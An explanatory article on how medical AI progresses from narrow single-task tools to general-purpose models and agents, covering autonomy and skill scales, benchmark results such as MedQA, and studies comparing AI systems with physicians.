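# Capability milestones between narrow medical AI and human-level general systems

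## Narrow tools, general systems and what lies between them

Some medical artificial intelligence (AI) programs do a single task, such as marking a possible tumour on a mammogram. A human-level general system, which nobody has built yet, could do the work of most professionals, including doctors, about as well as they do. A machine can gain the abilities between these two levels one at a time. It may be good at questioning patients long before it can manage their illnesses over years, and it may do both without being able to examine a swollen abdomen by touch.

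Researchers track this progress through capability milestones, which are stated tasks that a system can do at a stated level under stated conditions. One example is detecting more heart attacks in emergency patients than the standard criteria do from the same tracings. Several well-known forecasts use such milestones. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed competent AI doctors as an intermediate milestone that would warn of human-level AI, and others have predicted when AI would replace radiologists or practise without a doctor. Whether a forecast has come true depends heavily on what its author meant by "AI" and by "doctor".

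### Kinds of system

A narrow medical tool does one task. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* calls such models "narrow specialists". Queen of Hearts, for example, checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a severe heart attack. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that it identified these attacks more accurately than standard triage at three US sites, with far fewer false alarms. It cannot read a chest X-ray, and training it on more ECGs would not change that. *Super-Generalist* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, explains that extending a specialist model to a new task often means collecting new labelled examples and retraining from scratch.

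How much a system does without a person's approval is separate from how many things it can do, so a narrow system can work unsupervised. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 evaluation of a system that diagnosed diabetic eye disease in primary care autonomously, within that one fixed task.

Generalist medical AI handles many medical tasks and kinds of data, but only within medicine. MedVersa, which Fan and colleagues describe as a generalist imaging model, is a partial example because it focuses on images. Systems like it usually start from a foundation model. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) defines this as a large neural network that developers train on vast, varied data and then adapt to many tasks with little further training.

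A general-purpose model has even broader training and does both medical and non-medical work without having been built specifically for either. One example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used it with no extra medical training as the basis of AMIE, a system that questions patients by text chat. A general-purpose model that people use simply by conversing with it is usually called a chatbot. Most research on language models in medicine concerns general-purpose models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that purpose-built biomedical models made up no more than 2.6% of model mentions in any quarter.

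An AI agent is a model that works through several steps with tools, such as searching a record and placing an order. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built and tested MIRA, an agent that works inside an isolated copy of a hospital record system. It chats with a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and writes prescriptions, using 11 tools that offer more than 85,000 options. MIRA ran on two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. "Agent" therefore describes how a model is used, and the same model can be a chatbot in one setting and an agent in another.

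### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a 62-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with pressure in her chest. US guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of her arrival, according to the summary *Chest Pain Evaluation*. A nurse attaches the electrodes. A doctor asks when the pain began and which medicines she takes, then examines her for signs such as sweating and rapid breathing, which can suggest a heart attack, and for signs of other dangerous causes. Up to 6% of patients whose heart muscle is short of blood are sent home from the emergency department after a single normal ECG. Staff therefore also measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Acute Coronary Syndrome* gives the schedule for this test as once on arrival and again three to six hours after the symptoms began.

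Suppose the second troponin result is high. A cardiologist passes a thin tube into the arteries of her heart, finds a blockage and opens it. Somebody explains what happened and why she now needs several drugs. Over the following months, clinicians check her blood pressure, ask whether she is taking her tablets and adjust the doses. At her six-month visit she says she is breathless on the stairs, and her doctor has to work out whether her heart is weakening or a drug is to blame. If the hospital had sent her home after the first ECG, somebody would have been accountable for that decision.

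Narrow tools can already help in the first hours of emergency care. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* covers 24,511 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain in Sweden, 1.9% of whom had a heart attack from a suddenly blocked artery. An AI model flagged 62% of these heart attacks (its sensitivity), against 27% for the standard ECG criteria. Both methods correctly cleared 97.4% of the patients without a blockage (their specificity). In 1,000 such patients, about 19 would have a blocked artery. The model would catch 12 of them and the standard criteria 5, each with about 25 false alarms. The study left out ambulance patients with the most obvious ECGs, who bypassed the emergency department, so the remaining cases were harder to detect.

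Other narrow tools use blood tests. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes a 2019 model by Than and colleagues that combined age, sex and repeated troponin results in 11,011 patients. The model placed 69.5% of them in a low-risk group, and 99.7% of that group had not had the type of heart attack it was designed to detect.

The table marks what each kind of system could technically do for the woman with chest pain, leaving aside whether anyone permits it.

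| Step | Narrow tool | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question her | No | Yes | Yes, and it can file the answers in her record |
| Examine her | No | No | No; it can request an examination and read the findings |
| Order tests | No | Suggests them | Yes, inside the record system |
| Read tracings and images | Yes, one kind per tool | Partly, if someone uploads them | Partly; it can also call on a narrow tool |
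| Decide | Supplies one number or alert | Suggests a diagnosis and plan | Selects a diagnosis, a treatment and whether to admit her |
| Treat | No | No | Prescribes and books procedures; cannot perform them |
| Explain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor her for six months | One signal per tool | Only when she returns to the chat | Partly, if it stays connected to her record |
| Answer for errors | No | No | No |

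The agent column has less evidence behind it than its length suggests. Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on eight diagnoses. Two of them, pneumonia and a clot in the lung, can cause chest pain, but heart attack was not included.

### Capability, permission, deployment and replacement

A system reaches a capability milestone when researchers and developers get it to do the stated task in a test. It gains legal permission when a regulator allows its sale or use for a stated purpose. Deployment is its use with real patients, which hospitals and the patients themselves control. Replacement happens when employers pay fewer people to do the work, a decision that also depends on their budgets and on demand for care.

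Queen of Hearts, an AI tool that detects heart attacks from ECGs, had favourable results before news of its US approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first gave it a "breakthrough device" designation, an earlier step than permission to sell, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA sees promise in new AI model for heart attack detection*. UC Davis Health announced favourable results for the tool in November 2025. Powerful Medical's product page *Detect STEMI and OMI with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* cites more than 15 peer-reviewed studies with over 40,000 patients, but labels the tool "Not for clinical use" in the United States. News of FDA approval came in September 2026, according to MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical’s AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026).

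Regulatory approval is weak evidence that hospitals use a device. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,230 approved AI devices in radiology alone. After approval, a hospital still has to buy the device, connect it to its own systems and persuade staff to act on its alerts, and a list of approvals doesn't show whether any of this has happened.

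Medical AI can also be used for years without replacing physicians. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes products such as Aidoc and Viz.ai, which flag scans with signs of a stroke or a lung clot so that a radiologist sees them sooner. The radiologist then confirms or rejects the alert, writes the report and remains responsible for it. The review rightly separates automating a task from taking over a physician's whole job, but even a machine that could do the whole job would not determine how many physicians are employed. A department that reads scans twice as fast may employ fewer radiologists, or it may scan twice as many patients.

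The events do not have to happen in this order. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some language models are open to the public. Consumer health applications commonly involve no clinician. The woman with chest pain could have typed her symptoms into a chatbot before leaving home, even if no one had tested it on cases like hers.

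### How researchers test medical AI

The simplest tests are exam questions, which form a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and make it easy to compare models. Obuchowicz and colleagues cite a score of about 90% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Such a score is good evidence of medical knowledge, but McKinney and colleagues regard it as only an early signal because the questions mostly test recall at a single moment, whereas care unfolds in steps. The score also partly measures memory if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, while an emergency doctor is given no such list.

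Vignettes come closer to practice. A vignette is a written patient case, already selected and summarised, from which a doctor or model reasons to a diagnosis or plan. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave six vignettes to 50 physicians. On diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with access to it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Vignette studies can compare models with doctors and also show whether doctors make good use of a model, which they barely did in this trial.

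Vignettes do not test whether a system can collect the facts of a case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that other clinicians have already done that work in writing the case, and that text-only contests favour the AI. It calls the resulting claims of superiority "scientifically invalid". That verdict is too sweeping, because vignettes do measure reasoning from assembled facts, which is a real part of a doctor's job. However, a better score on that part does not establish that the AI is a better doctor.

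In consultations with actors, an AI system has to question the patient itself. Medical schools have long examined students this way, using trained actors who play patients from a script. In a study by Tu and colleagues, also included in the summary of trials just cited, an earlier version of AMIE and 20 primary care physicians held text consultations across 159 scenarios. Each produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. AMIE's first choice was correct in 78% of cases and the physicians' in 66%. However, the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat and could not examine anyone. Actors also behave more predictably than real patients. Brodeur and colleagues list what scripted encounters miss, including anxiety, unexpected symptoms and wide differences in how people talk and how well they understand health information.

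In tests that replay hospital records, researchers hide the outcome of a real past case, let the system request information step by step, and compare its choices with what happened. On 311 such cases, MIRA's diagnosis was correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians using the same interface. These tests can also reveal wasteful or dangerous steps on the way to a correct answer, and *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of agents should score those steps as well as the final output. MIRA, for instance, requested 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the physicians requested 28%.

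Evaluations based on past records are limited because a record contains results only for tests ordered at the time and shows the outcome only of the treatment the patient received. MIRA's "patient" was a language model working from the history in the discharge summary, which is tidier than how a person in pain talks. Ferber and colleagues add that the public database that the cases came from may have been in the models' training data, and suggest treating the scores as a possible upper limit.

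A model's score can depend as much on which patients are tested as on which test is used. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* found that an ECG model flagged 93.8% of heart attacks with a visible culprit artery. Doctors had already called in the catheter team for all 2,523 patients because of their tracings. The Swedish figure of 62% comes from a different model with its own threshold, but also from ordinary emergency patients, many of whose heart attacks the standard criteria miss. The Swedish study is the better guide for the woman in the example.

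Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients, having it question 100 people before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every chat, ready to step in, but none had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but blinded reviewers rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. Because every patient used AMIE, the study could not establish whether anyone fared better because of it.

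That takes a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI or the alternative, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. But randomisation alone is not enough. Goh and colleagues randomised doctors, and no patients took part. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did randomise patients, between November 2025 and May 2026, but compared two versions of a purpose-designed agent with a minimally instructed chatbot. This design can show which kind of AI prepares people better for an appointment, but not whether either is better than no AI. The choice of outcome also matters. McKinney and colleagues note that the outcomes easiest to attribute to a model are often less important to patients than survival, which depends on many other factors.

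Trials of any sort are rare, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues found only 84 randomised trials among their 11,628 papers (0.7%). Of the trials that named a model, half did not specify the version, and 62% studied a model family that its developer had discontinued. The median trial in this group evaluated a model released 21 months before publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag mainly to researchers' choice of model rather than to the time that trials take. Exam questions and vignettes tend to make AI look more ready for the clinic than it is, but the trials that could correct this impression often test weaker models than those now available and so understate what current models can do.

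## Scales for autonomy, breadth and skill

A test score covers one task under one set of conditions. Researchers have proposed numbered scales to place a whole system between an assistant and an independent practitioner. Several are modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Together, the scales rate how far a system acts without a person's approval (autonomy), how many kinds of task it can do (breadth) and how well it does them compared with people (skill). Some scales mix these up, which is one reason people disagree about whether medical AI is already autonomous.

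### Who responds to the patient

Developers and regulators have usually sorted medical algorithms into two groups, assistive and autonomous. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak considered this too coarse and proposed five levels in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on a Harvard laboratory's website, describes the levels as a risk-based model meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who monitors the patient and responds to events, and on whether a human decision-maker is available as a backup. It also depends on how narrowly the developers have limited the field of medicine and health system it can be used in, and the patients it can be used for.

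*When Doctors and AI Interact*, an article on human responsibility for AI's risks, lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. At Level 1, an ECG program for the woman with chest pain highlights the suspicious part of her tracing. At Level 2 it adds the probability of a blocked artery, and a doctor decides what to do. At Level 3 the program watches the tracings and calls the catheter team, with a doctor ready to take over. At Level 4 no doctor stands by, but the program handles only the kinds of patient and hospital its developers intended it for. At Level 5 it can work alone with any patient in any medical setting.

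The largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for responding moves from the clinician to the machine. Bitterman and colleagues would hold the clinician liable for errors at the first two levels. They cite the American Medical Association's view that developers should be liable for autonomous systems. At Level 3, liability would depend on whether the AI caused the error or the doctor did after stepping in. This could be hard to establish if the patient was already deteriorating when the doctor took over.

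*When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that "autonomy" is hard to define for medical AI, because many people shape the instructions that an algorithm follows. This matters more for assigning blame after an error than for work on the ward, where staff mainly need to know whether anyone will notice if the program misses something.

### What a language model may do

The 2020 model predates ChatGPT and fits alarms and image readers better than systems that converse. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, proposed a scale for large language models (LLMs) that depends on what the model is allowed to do:

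- L0 (inform): the model explains medicine in general terms, for example by answering "What is MRI?", and gives no personal advice. Evaluators check that its answers are accurate, complete and readable.
- L1 (transform and aggregate): it reorganises existing information, for example by extracting the list of medicines from a discharge note. Evaluators check whether anything is missing and whether each item can be traced to its source.
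- L2 (decision support): it makes recommendations for a particular patient, such as whether an MRI scan is appropriate, but cannot change the record. Evaluators also check how often it breaks guidelines and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.
- L3 (agents under supervision): it gathers earlier results, drafts the order for the scan and queues it for a clinician to sign. Evaluators now have to check every action as well as the answer.

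Problems left unsolved at one level also affect the levels above it. If a model misses a blood thinner when it extracts the medicines at L1, it may draft a dangerous prescription at L3.

Ye and colleagues also argue that a system should act only when it can keep its error rate below a target, and otherwise pass the case to a person. They would prefer 99% accuracy on a fifth of cases to 80% accuracy on four-fifths. In 1,000 cases, the first system would make about two errors and leave 800 cases to clinicians. The second would make about 160 errors, with no indication of which cases were wrong. The first is safer if clinicians have time for the other 800.

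The scale stops at supervised action. Ye and colleagues leave independent action to future systems, which might carry out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance. They also warn that busy clinicians may accept suggestions too readily or ignore alerts, so a system can be classed as L3 even though nobody really checks its work. An older ten-level scale by Sheridan, summarised in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, makes a distinction that the medical schemes lack. At Sheridan's Level 5 the machine acts if the user approves, while at Level 6 it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. If a doctor overlooks a drafted prescription, the patient therefore gets the drug at Level 6 but not at Level 5.

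### Three levels for medical agents

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels, adapted from scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots. A Level 1 agent suggests findings or fills in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. A Level 2 agent divides up the task, uses specialised tools and presents a combined result for a clinician to review. A Level 3 agent runs the whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to diagnosing the patient, writing the report and scheduling follow-up. It involves a person only in exceptional cases. Zhu and colleagues surveyed more than 300 studies, mostly on medical imaging, and concluded that no current system fully achieves Level 3.

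That conclusion seems to conflict with the record of IDx-DR, a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creators assume medical liability. Their example is diagnosing diabetic eye disease where the patient receives care. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* rates IDx-DR as fully automated, the top level of the 2020 scale.

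Both assessments are reasonable because they apply different standards of breadth. IDx-DR answers one question by itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues require an agent to complete a chain of different tasks. However, Level 4 of the 2020 model suits IDx-DR better than Level 5, which requires a system to work in any medical setting. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 increases a system's breadth, which the model counts as greater autonomy, but doesn't further reduce human control over a given decision.

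### Skill and breadth in "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the three axes more clearly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for a human-level general system. The paper defines five levels of performance. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

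The framework combines these levels with two degrees of generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They rate the chatbots of 2023 as general but only Emerging, because a system's overall level depends on its performance across most tasks.

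The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill being rated. For reading ECGs, that could mean all doctors or only cardiologists, and the choice could change the rating. A model that outperforms 90% of family doctors might still be worse than the median cardiologist.

Autonomy has its own six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that designers may sensibly choose a lower one. A hospital could use a Virtuoso system only as a consultant. It could also give a mediocre system full control, which would raise its autonomy without improving its skill.

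*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It also finds that the framework needs to specify more fully how percentiles correspond to levels, and that the choice and revision of benchmarks still depend on the laboratory that wrote the framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer an alternative with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the original framework for treating generality as all or nothing, and based their own levels on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

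Their criticism is particularly relevant to medicine. A generalist medical AI that could do every non-physical task in a hospital, but nothing outside medicine, would probably count as narrow under Morris and colleagues' definition. That would put it in the same column as Queen of Hearts, which only reads ECGs.

Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a general system must master and what share of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, finds that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. There is therefore no complete test for updating the Emerging rating that Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023, and that rating cannot be assumed to apply to current models.

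### Testing for medical superintelligence

In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means something like the Superhuman level across a wide range of tasks. The *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (July 2026) applies the word to medicine. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the comment calls current benchmarks inadequate for such systems. It proposes testing the systems before hospitals deploy them, with standardised tests based on clinical tasks that reflect the complexity of real care.

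The comment's supplementary tables list eight comparisons of physicians with AI systems, published between 2024 and 2026. The AI working alone scored higher in all eight, but most of the studies used simulated or carefully edited cases, and the supplement states that the findings do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. It adds that a model with near-perfect scores on knowledge questions may still reason poorly when new information conflicts with the old.

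The small number of physicians is a further problem. The supplement gives average scores for groups of physicians, and a system that beats the average is probably at least Competent, but need not be Expert or Superhuman. Even outscoring all of 20 randomly chosen physicians would be weak evidence for the Expert level, because a system better than only 86% of physicians would do so about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that it belonged in the top 1%, a system would have to outscore every physician in a random group of about 300. Seven of the eight comparisons involved fewer than 100 physicians.

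### Examining AI as doctors are examined

Medical schools and regulators already have ways to decide who may practise, and some researchers would adapt them for AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to a junior doctor with excellent exam results, whom no medical practice would hire on those results alone. UK medical students take a written test of applied knowledge and a separate assessment of clinical and professional skills, in which they respond to situations from practice. Sun and colleagues want AI to face similarly varied assessments.

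Written exams can overstate a model's medical skill. GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never choose. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote exam questions to make "none of the other answers" the right choice. The questions required the same reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third. Exams also leave out much of the work of care. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues object to tests based on physicians' knowledge because they poorly represent what nurses and other staff know.

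Sun and colleagues would instead measure underlying abilities, which psychologists call constructs. For example, examiners could assess empathy by rating an AI's replies to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. Such a conversation has no standard answer that a model could have memorised, but several examiners would have to agree on the ratings. Sun and colleagues caution that abilities defined for people may not match those of AI.

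This approach is attractive because it might let examiners predict how a model would do on tasks they had never set. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' performance on 27 tasks. If a few abilities also explained most clinical performance, examiners could make such predictions, and doctors could then concentrate on checking the borderline cases.

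Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*. They describe clinical competence along eight dimensions. Five describe the work: the condition, phase of care, setting, professional role and task. The other three describe how the AI engages with human reasoning, including how much authority it has. There are billions of possible combinations, and they argue that success in one provides minimal evidence about another. They note that fewer than 6% of externally validated radiology models maintained their original performance.

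The evidence for the two positions comes from different kinds of system. Narrow image models can depend heavily on the scanners and patients in their training data, so their failures elsewhere do not show that a broad language model would be equally fragile. But the 82% figure comes from general language tasks, not clinical ones. Until researchers find similar factors in clinical work, a hospital should test an AI system on its own patients, whatever exams it has passed.

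### Four systems on three axes

The table places four kinds of system on the separate axes. The skill ratings are approximate.

| System | Autonomy | Breadth | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-screening device (IDx-DR) | Decides without a clinician | One disease | Probably Competent or better on that disease |
| Chest X-ray reader | Usually marks findings for a radiologist | One type of image, several findings | Varies with the finding and the hospital |
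| General chatbot | Advises; takes no action | Medicine and many other subjects | Above the average doctor on some written cases; uneven elsewhere |
| Record-using agent (MIRA) | Orders tests and prescribes unaided, in a simulation only | Eight diagnoses tested, using general-purpose models | Above the average doctor in diagnosing those eight |

IDx-DR has the most autonomy with real patients and the least breadth, while the chatbot is far broader but has no power to act. Greater breadth does not necessarily mean less medical skill. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) quotes a study by Viswanath and colleagues in which leading general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools in all three evaluations.

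The X-ray reader shows that autonomy can change while skill stays the same. Suppose a hospital lets the reader issue reports on normal X-rays by itself, with no radiologist as backup to catch its errors. The reader moves from Level 2 to Level 4 of the 2020 model, although its software and error rate have not changed.

A chatbot is at L0 on Ye and colleagues' scale when someone asks what an MRI scan is, and at L2 when the same person asks whether to have one. The 2020 model has no suitable level for a patient who consults a chatbot alone at home, because neither the chatbot nor a clinician monitors her or responds if she collapses.

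MIRA's autonomy depends on the setting. In its test, it worked through emergency cases without asking for approval, which resembles Zhu and colleagues' Level 3 on a small scale. If a hospital required a doctor's signature on each order, MIRA would drop to Level 2 on that scale, roughly equivalent to Ye and colleagues' L3. MIRA also illustrates a weakness of rating skill by comparison with people. According to the *Nature Medicine* supplement, it outperformed the physicians by requesting 53.5% of the relevant procedures to their 38.3%, but it still missed almost half.

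### Equal steps and a fixed order

The same level number has several meanings. This is one reason to doubt that levels are evenly spaced and that every system must pass through them in order, as their numbering implies.

| Scale | Meaning of Level 3 |
|---|---|
| 2020 model for medical AI | Acts by itself, with a clinician as backup |
| Ye and colleagues | Prepares actions for a clinician to sign |
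| Zhu and colleagues | Runs a whole workflow and involves people only in exceptional cases |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Works with a person as an equal |

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide important differences. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves risky actions and remains accountable. This takes longer than quoting a number, but a hospital can check it.

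The steps within each scale are unequal, so reaching Level 3 of five doesn't mean a system is 60% of the way to independent practice. On Morris and colleagues' performance scale, 40 percentile points separate Competent from Expert, but only nine separate Expert from Virtuoso. In the 2020 model, one step transfers responsibility from a doctor to a machine, while another only widens the range of settings.

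Systems also do not have to pass through the levels in order. IDx-DR made decisions without a clinician years before chatbots became common, yet it still cannot explain an MRI scan or extract a list of medicines, which are tasks at the lowest two levels of Ye and colleagues' scheme. Morris and colleagues accept that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and suggest that a system able to learn new skills could advance especially quickly.

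The objection is right about forecasting. If a system reached Level 2 in 2024 and Level 3 in 2026, that would be no reason to expect Level 4 in 2028. The objection is weaker when regulators and hospitals use levels to decide what evidence to require. Bitterman and colleagues recommend testing AI for safety as an assistant before evaluating it as an autonomous system, so that a clinician can catch its early mistakes. A hospital can insist on that order even if the system is technically able to work autonomously from the start.

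## From one-task tools to general-purpose models

General-purpose models acquired medical skills as part of much broader training, and by 2026 they were competing with products built for doctors. Their development did not follow the order implied by numbered levels of breadth, in which medical AI expands step by step from one disease to all of medicine and then to other fields.

### Why a classifier cannot change tasks

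To build a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. A neural network turns the pixels of each image into one number, the estimated probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, called parameters, until that number matches the labels as closely as possible. A program that sorts inputs into fixed categories like this is called a classifier. Given an X-ray of a broken rib, this one can only return a probability of pneumonia, because it has no output for fractures. A new task therefore usually requires new labels and retraining, after which the developers must check that the program still recognises pneumonia.

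A general-purpose model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of books, articles and web pages. Many such models also learn from images, and further training makes them follow instructions. Because the request and the answer are both text, a user can switch from pneumonia to fractures by typing a different question. The answer may still be poor, for example because the model learned from thousands of written descriptions of rib fractures but few X-rays of them.

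At first, this flexibility came with lower accuracy. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical text and tuned for one task substantially outperformed general models that received only instructions and examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every other language model tested, including the medical ones, but it scored 71.3 at finding disease names in text, on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best specialised system scored 90.0. Medical training still helped smaller open models, which beat general models of the same size on clinical reasoning. GPT-4's lead therefore shows only that other advantages can outweigh medical training.

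### The 2023 plan for a medical generalist

In April 2023, Moor, Banerjee and colleagues proposed generalist medical AI in *Nature*. The model would take on new tasks described in plain language, combine scans, laboratory results and notes, and reason with medical knowledge. It might draft a full radiology report or advise staff at the bedside, and hospitals would no longer need a separate program for each finding.

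Much of this has happened, but often with models that weren't made for medicine. General-purpose models now accept plain-language instructions and mixtures of text and images, and Google based AMIE on one of them. MedVersa, the imaging model described earlier, is closer to the original plan. The best-known commercial products cover all of medicine but a narrower range of data. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI answers questions for users of an established clinical reference work. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a study of both products, a reviewer called them medically "generalist" because they take questions from every discipline, and noted that both are built on large language models.

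*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted a lack of conclusive real-world evidence that medically tuned models consistently outperform general ones in daily clinical work.

### Licensing questions, from failure to full marks

The usual exam benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2020, their best method got 36.7% of the English questions right. In late 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM reached 67.6%, above the roughly 60% usually needed to pass, and GPT-4 scored about 90% the following year. OpenAI's o1-preview later scored 96%, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026 an OpenEvidence model named Darwin became the first to score 100%, according to *OpenEvidence’s new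 model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

A test is saturated once most systems answer nearly every question correctly. It can no longer distinguish a system that has just mastered the material from one that is far better, and the few remaining errors may reflect chance or a badly worded question. It also doesn't show how much a system would have to improve to handle work the test leaves out.

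*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with near-perfect scores on one test can do much worse, and differ widely, on another. Ten models answered between 311 and 318 of 319 questions on medical guidelines correctly. The same models then received 365 complete laboratory reports from real patients, with little background and no statement of the problem, and earned between 18% and 45% of the available points. The drop is partly due to the scoring, because the reports required open-ended answers that met several criteria, whereas each guideline question had one correct choice.

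Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern across 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Leading models scored 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests closer to practice. They call this a gap between knowledge and practice, but its size is uncertain because the tests use different units. A score of 60% might mean six correct diagnoses in ten, or 60% of the points for a set of written answers.

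### General models against clinical products

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first evaluation used 500 MedQA questions. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The third evaluation also tested the AI summaries in Google Search. The scores below come from Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, written for the German technology outlet heise.

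| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' questions, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google Search AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models' lead varied greatly between evaluations. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, but the gap on HealthBench was much larger. On the clinicians' questions, every general model scored at least a quarter of a point higher than either clinical product, but the physicians found no significant difference in safety. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of these questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models. According to the *Peer Review File*, OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, and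 Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

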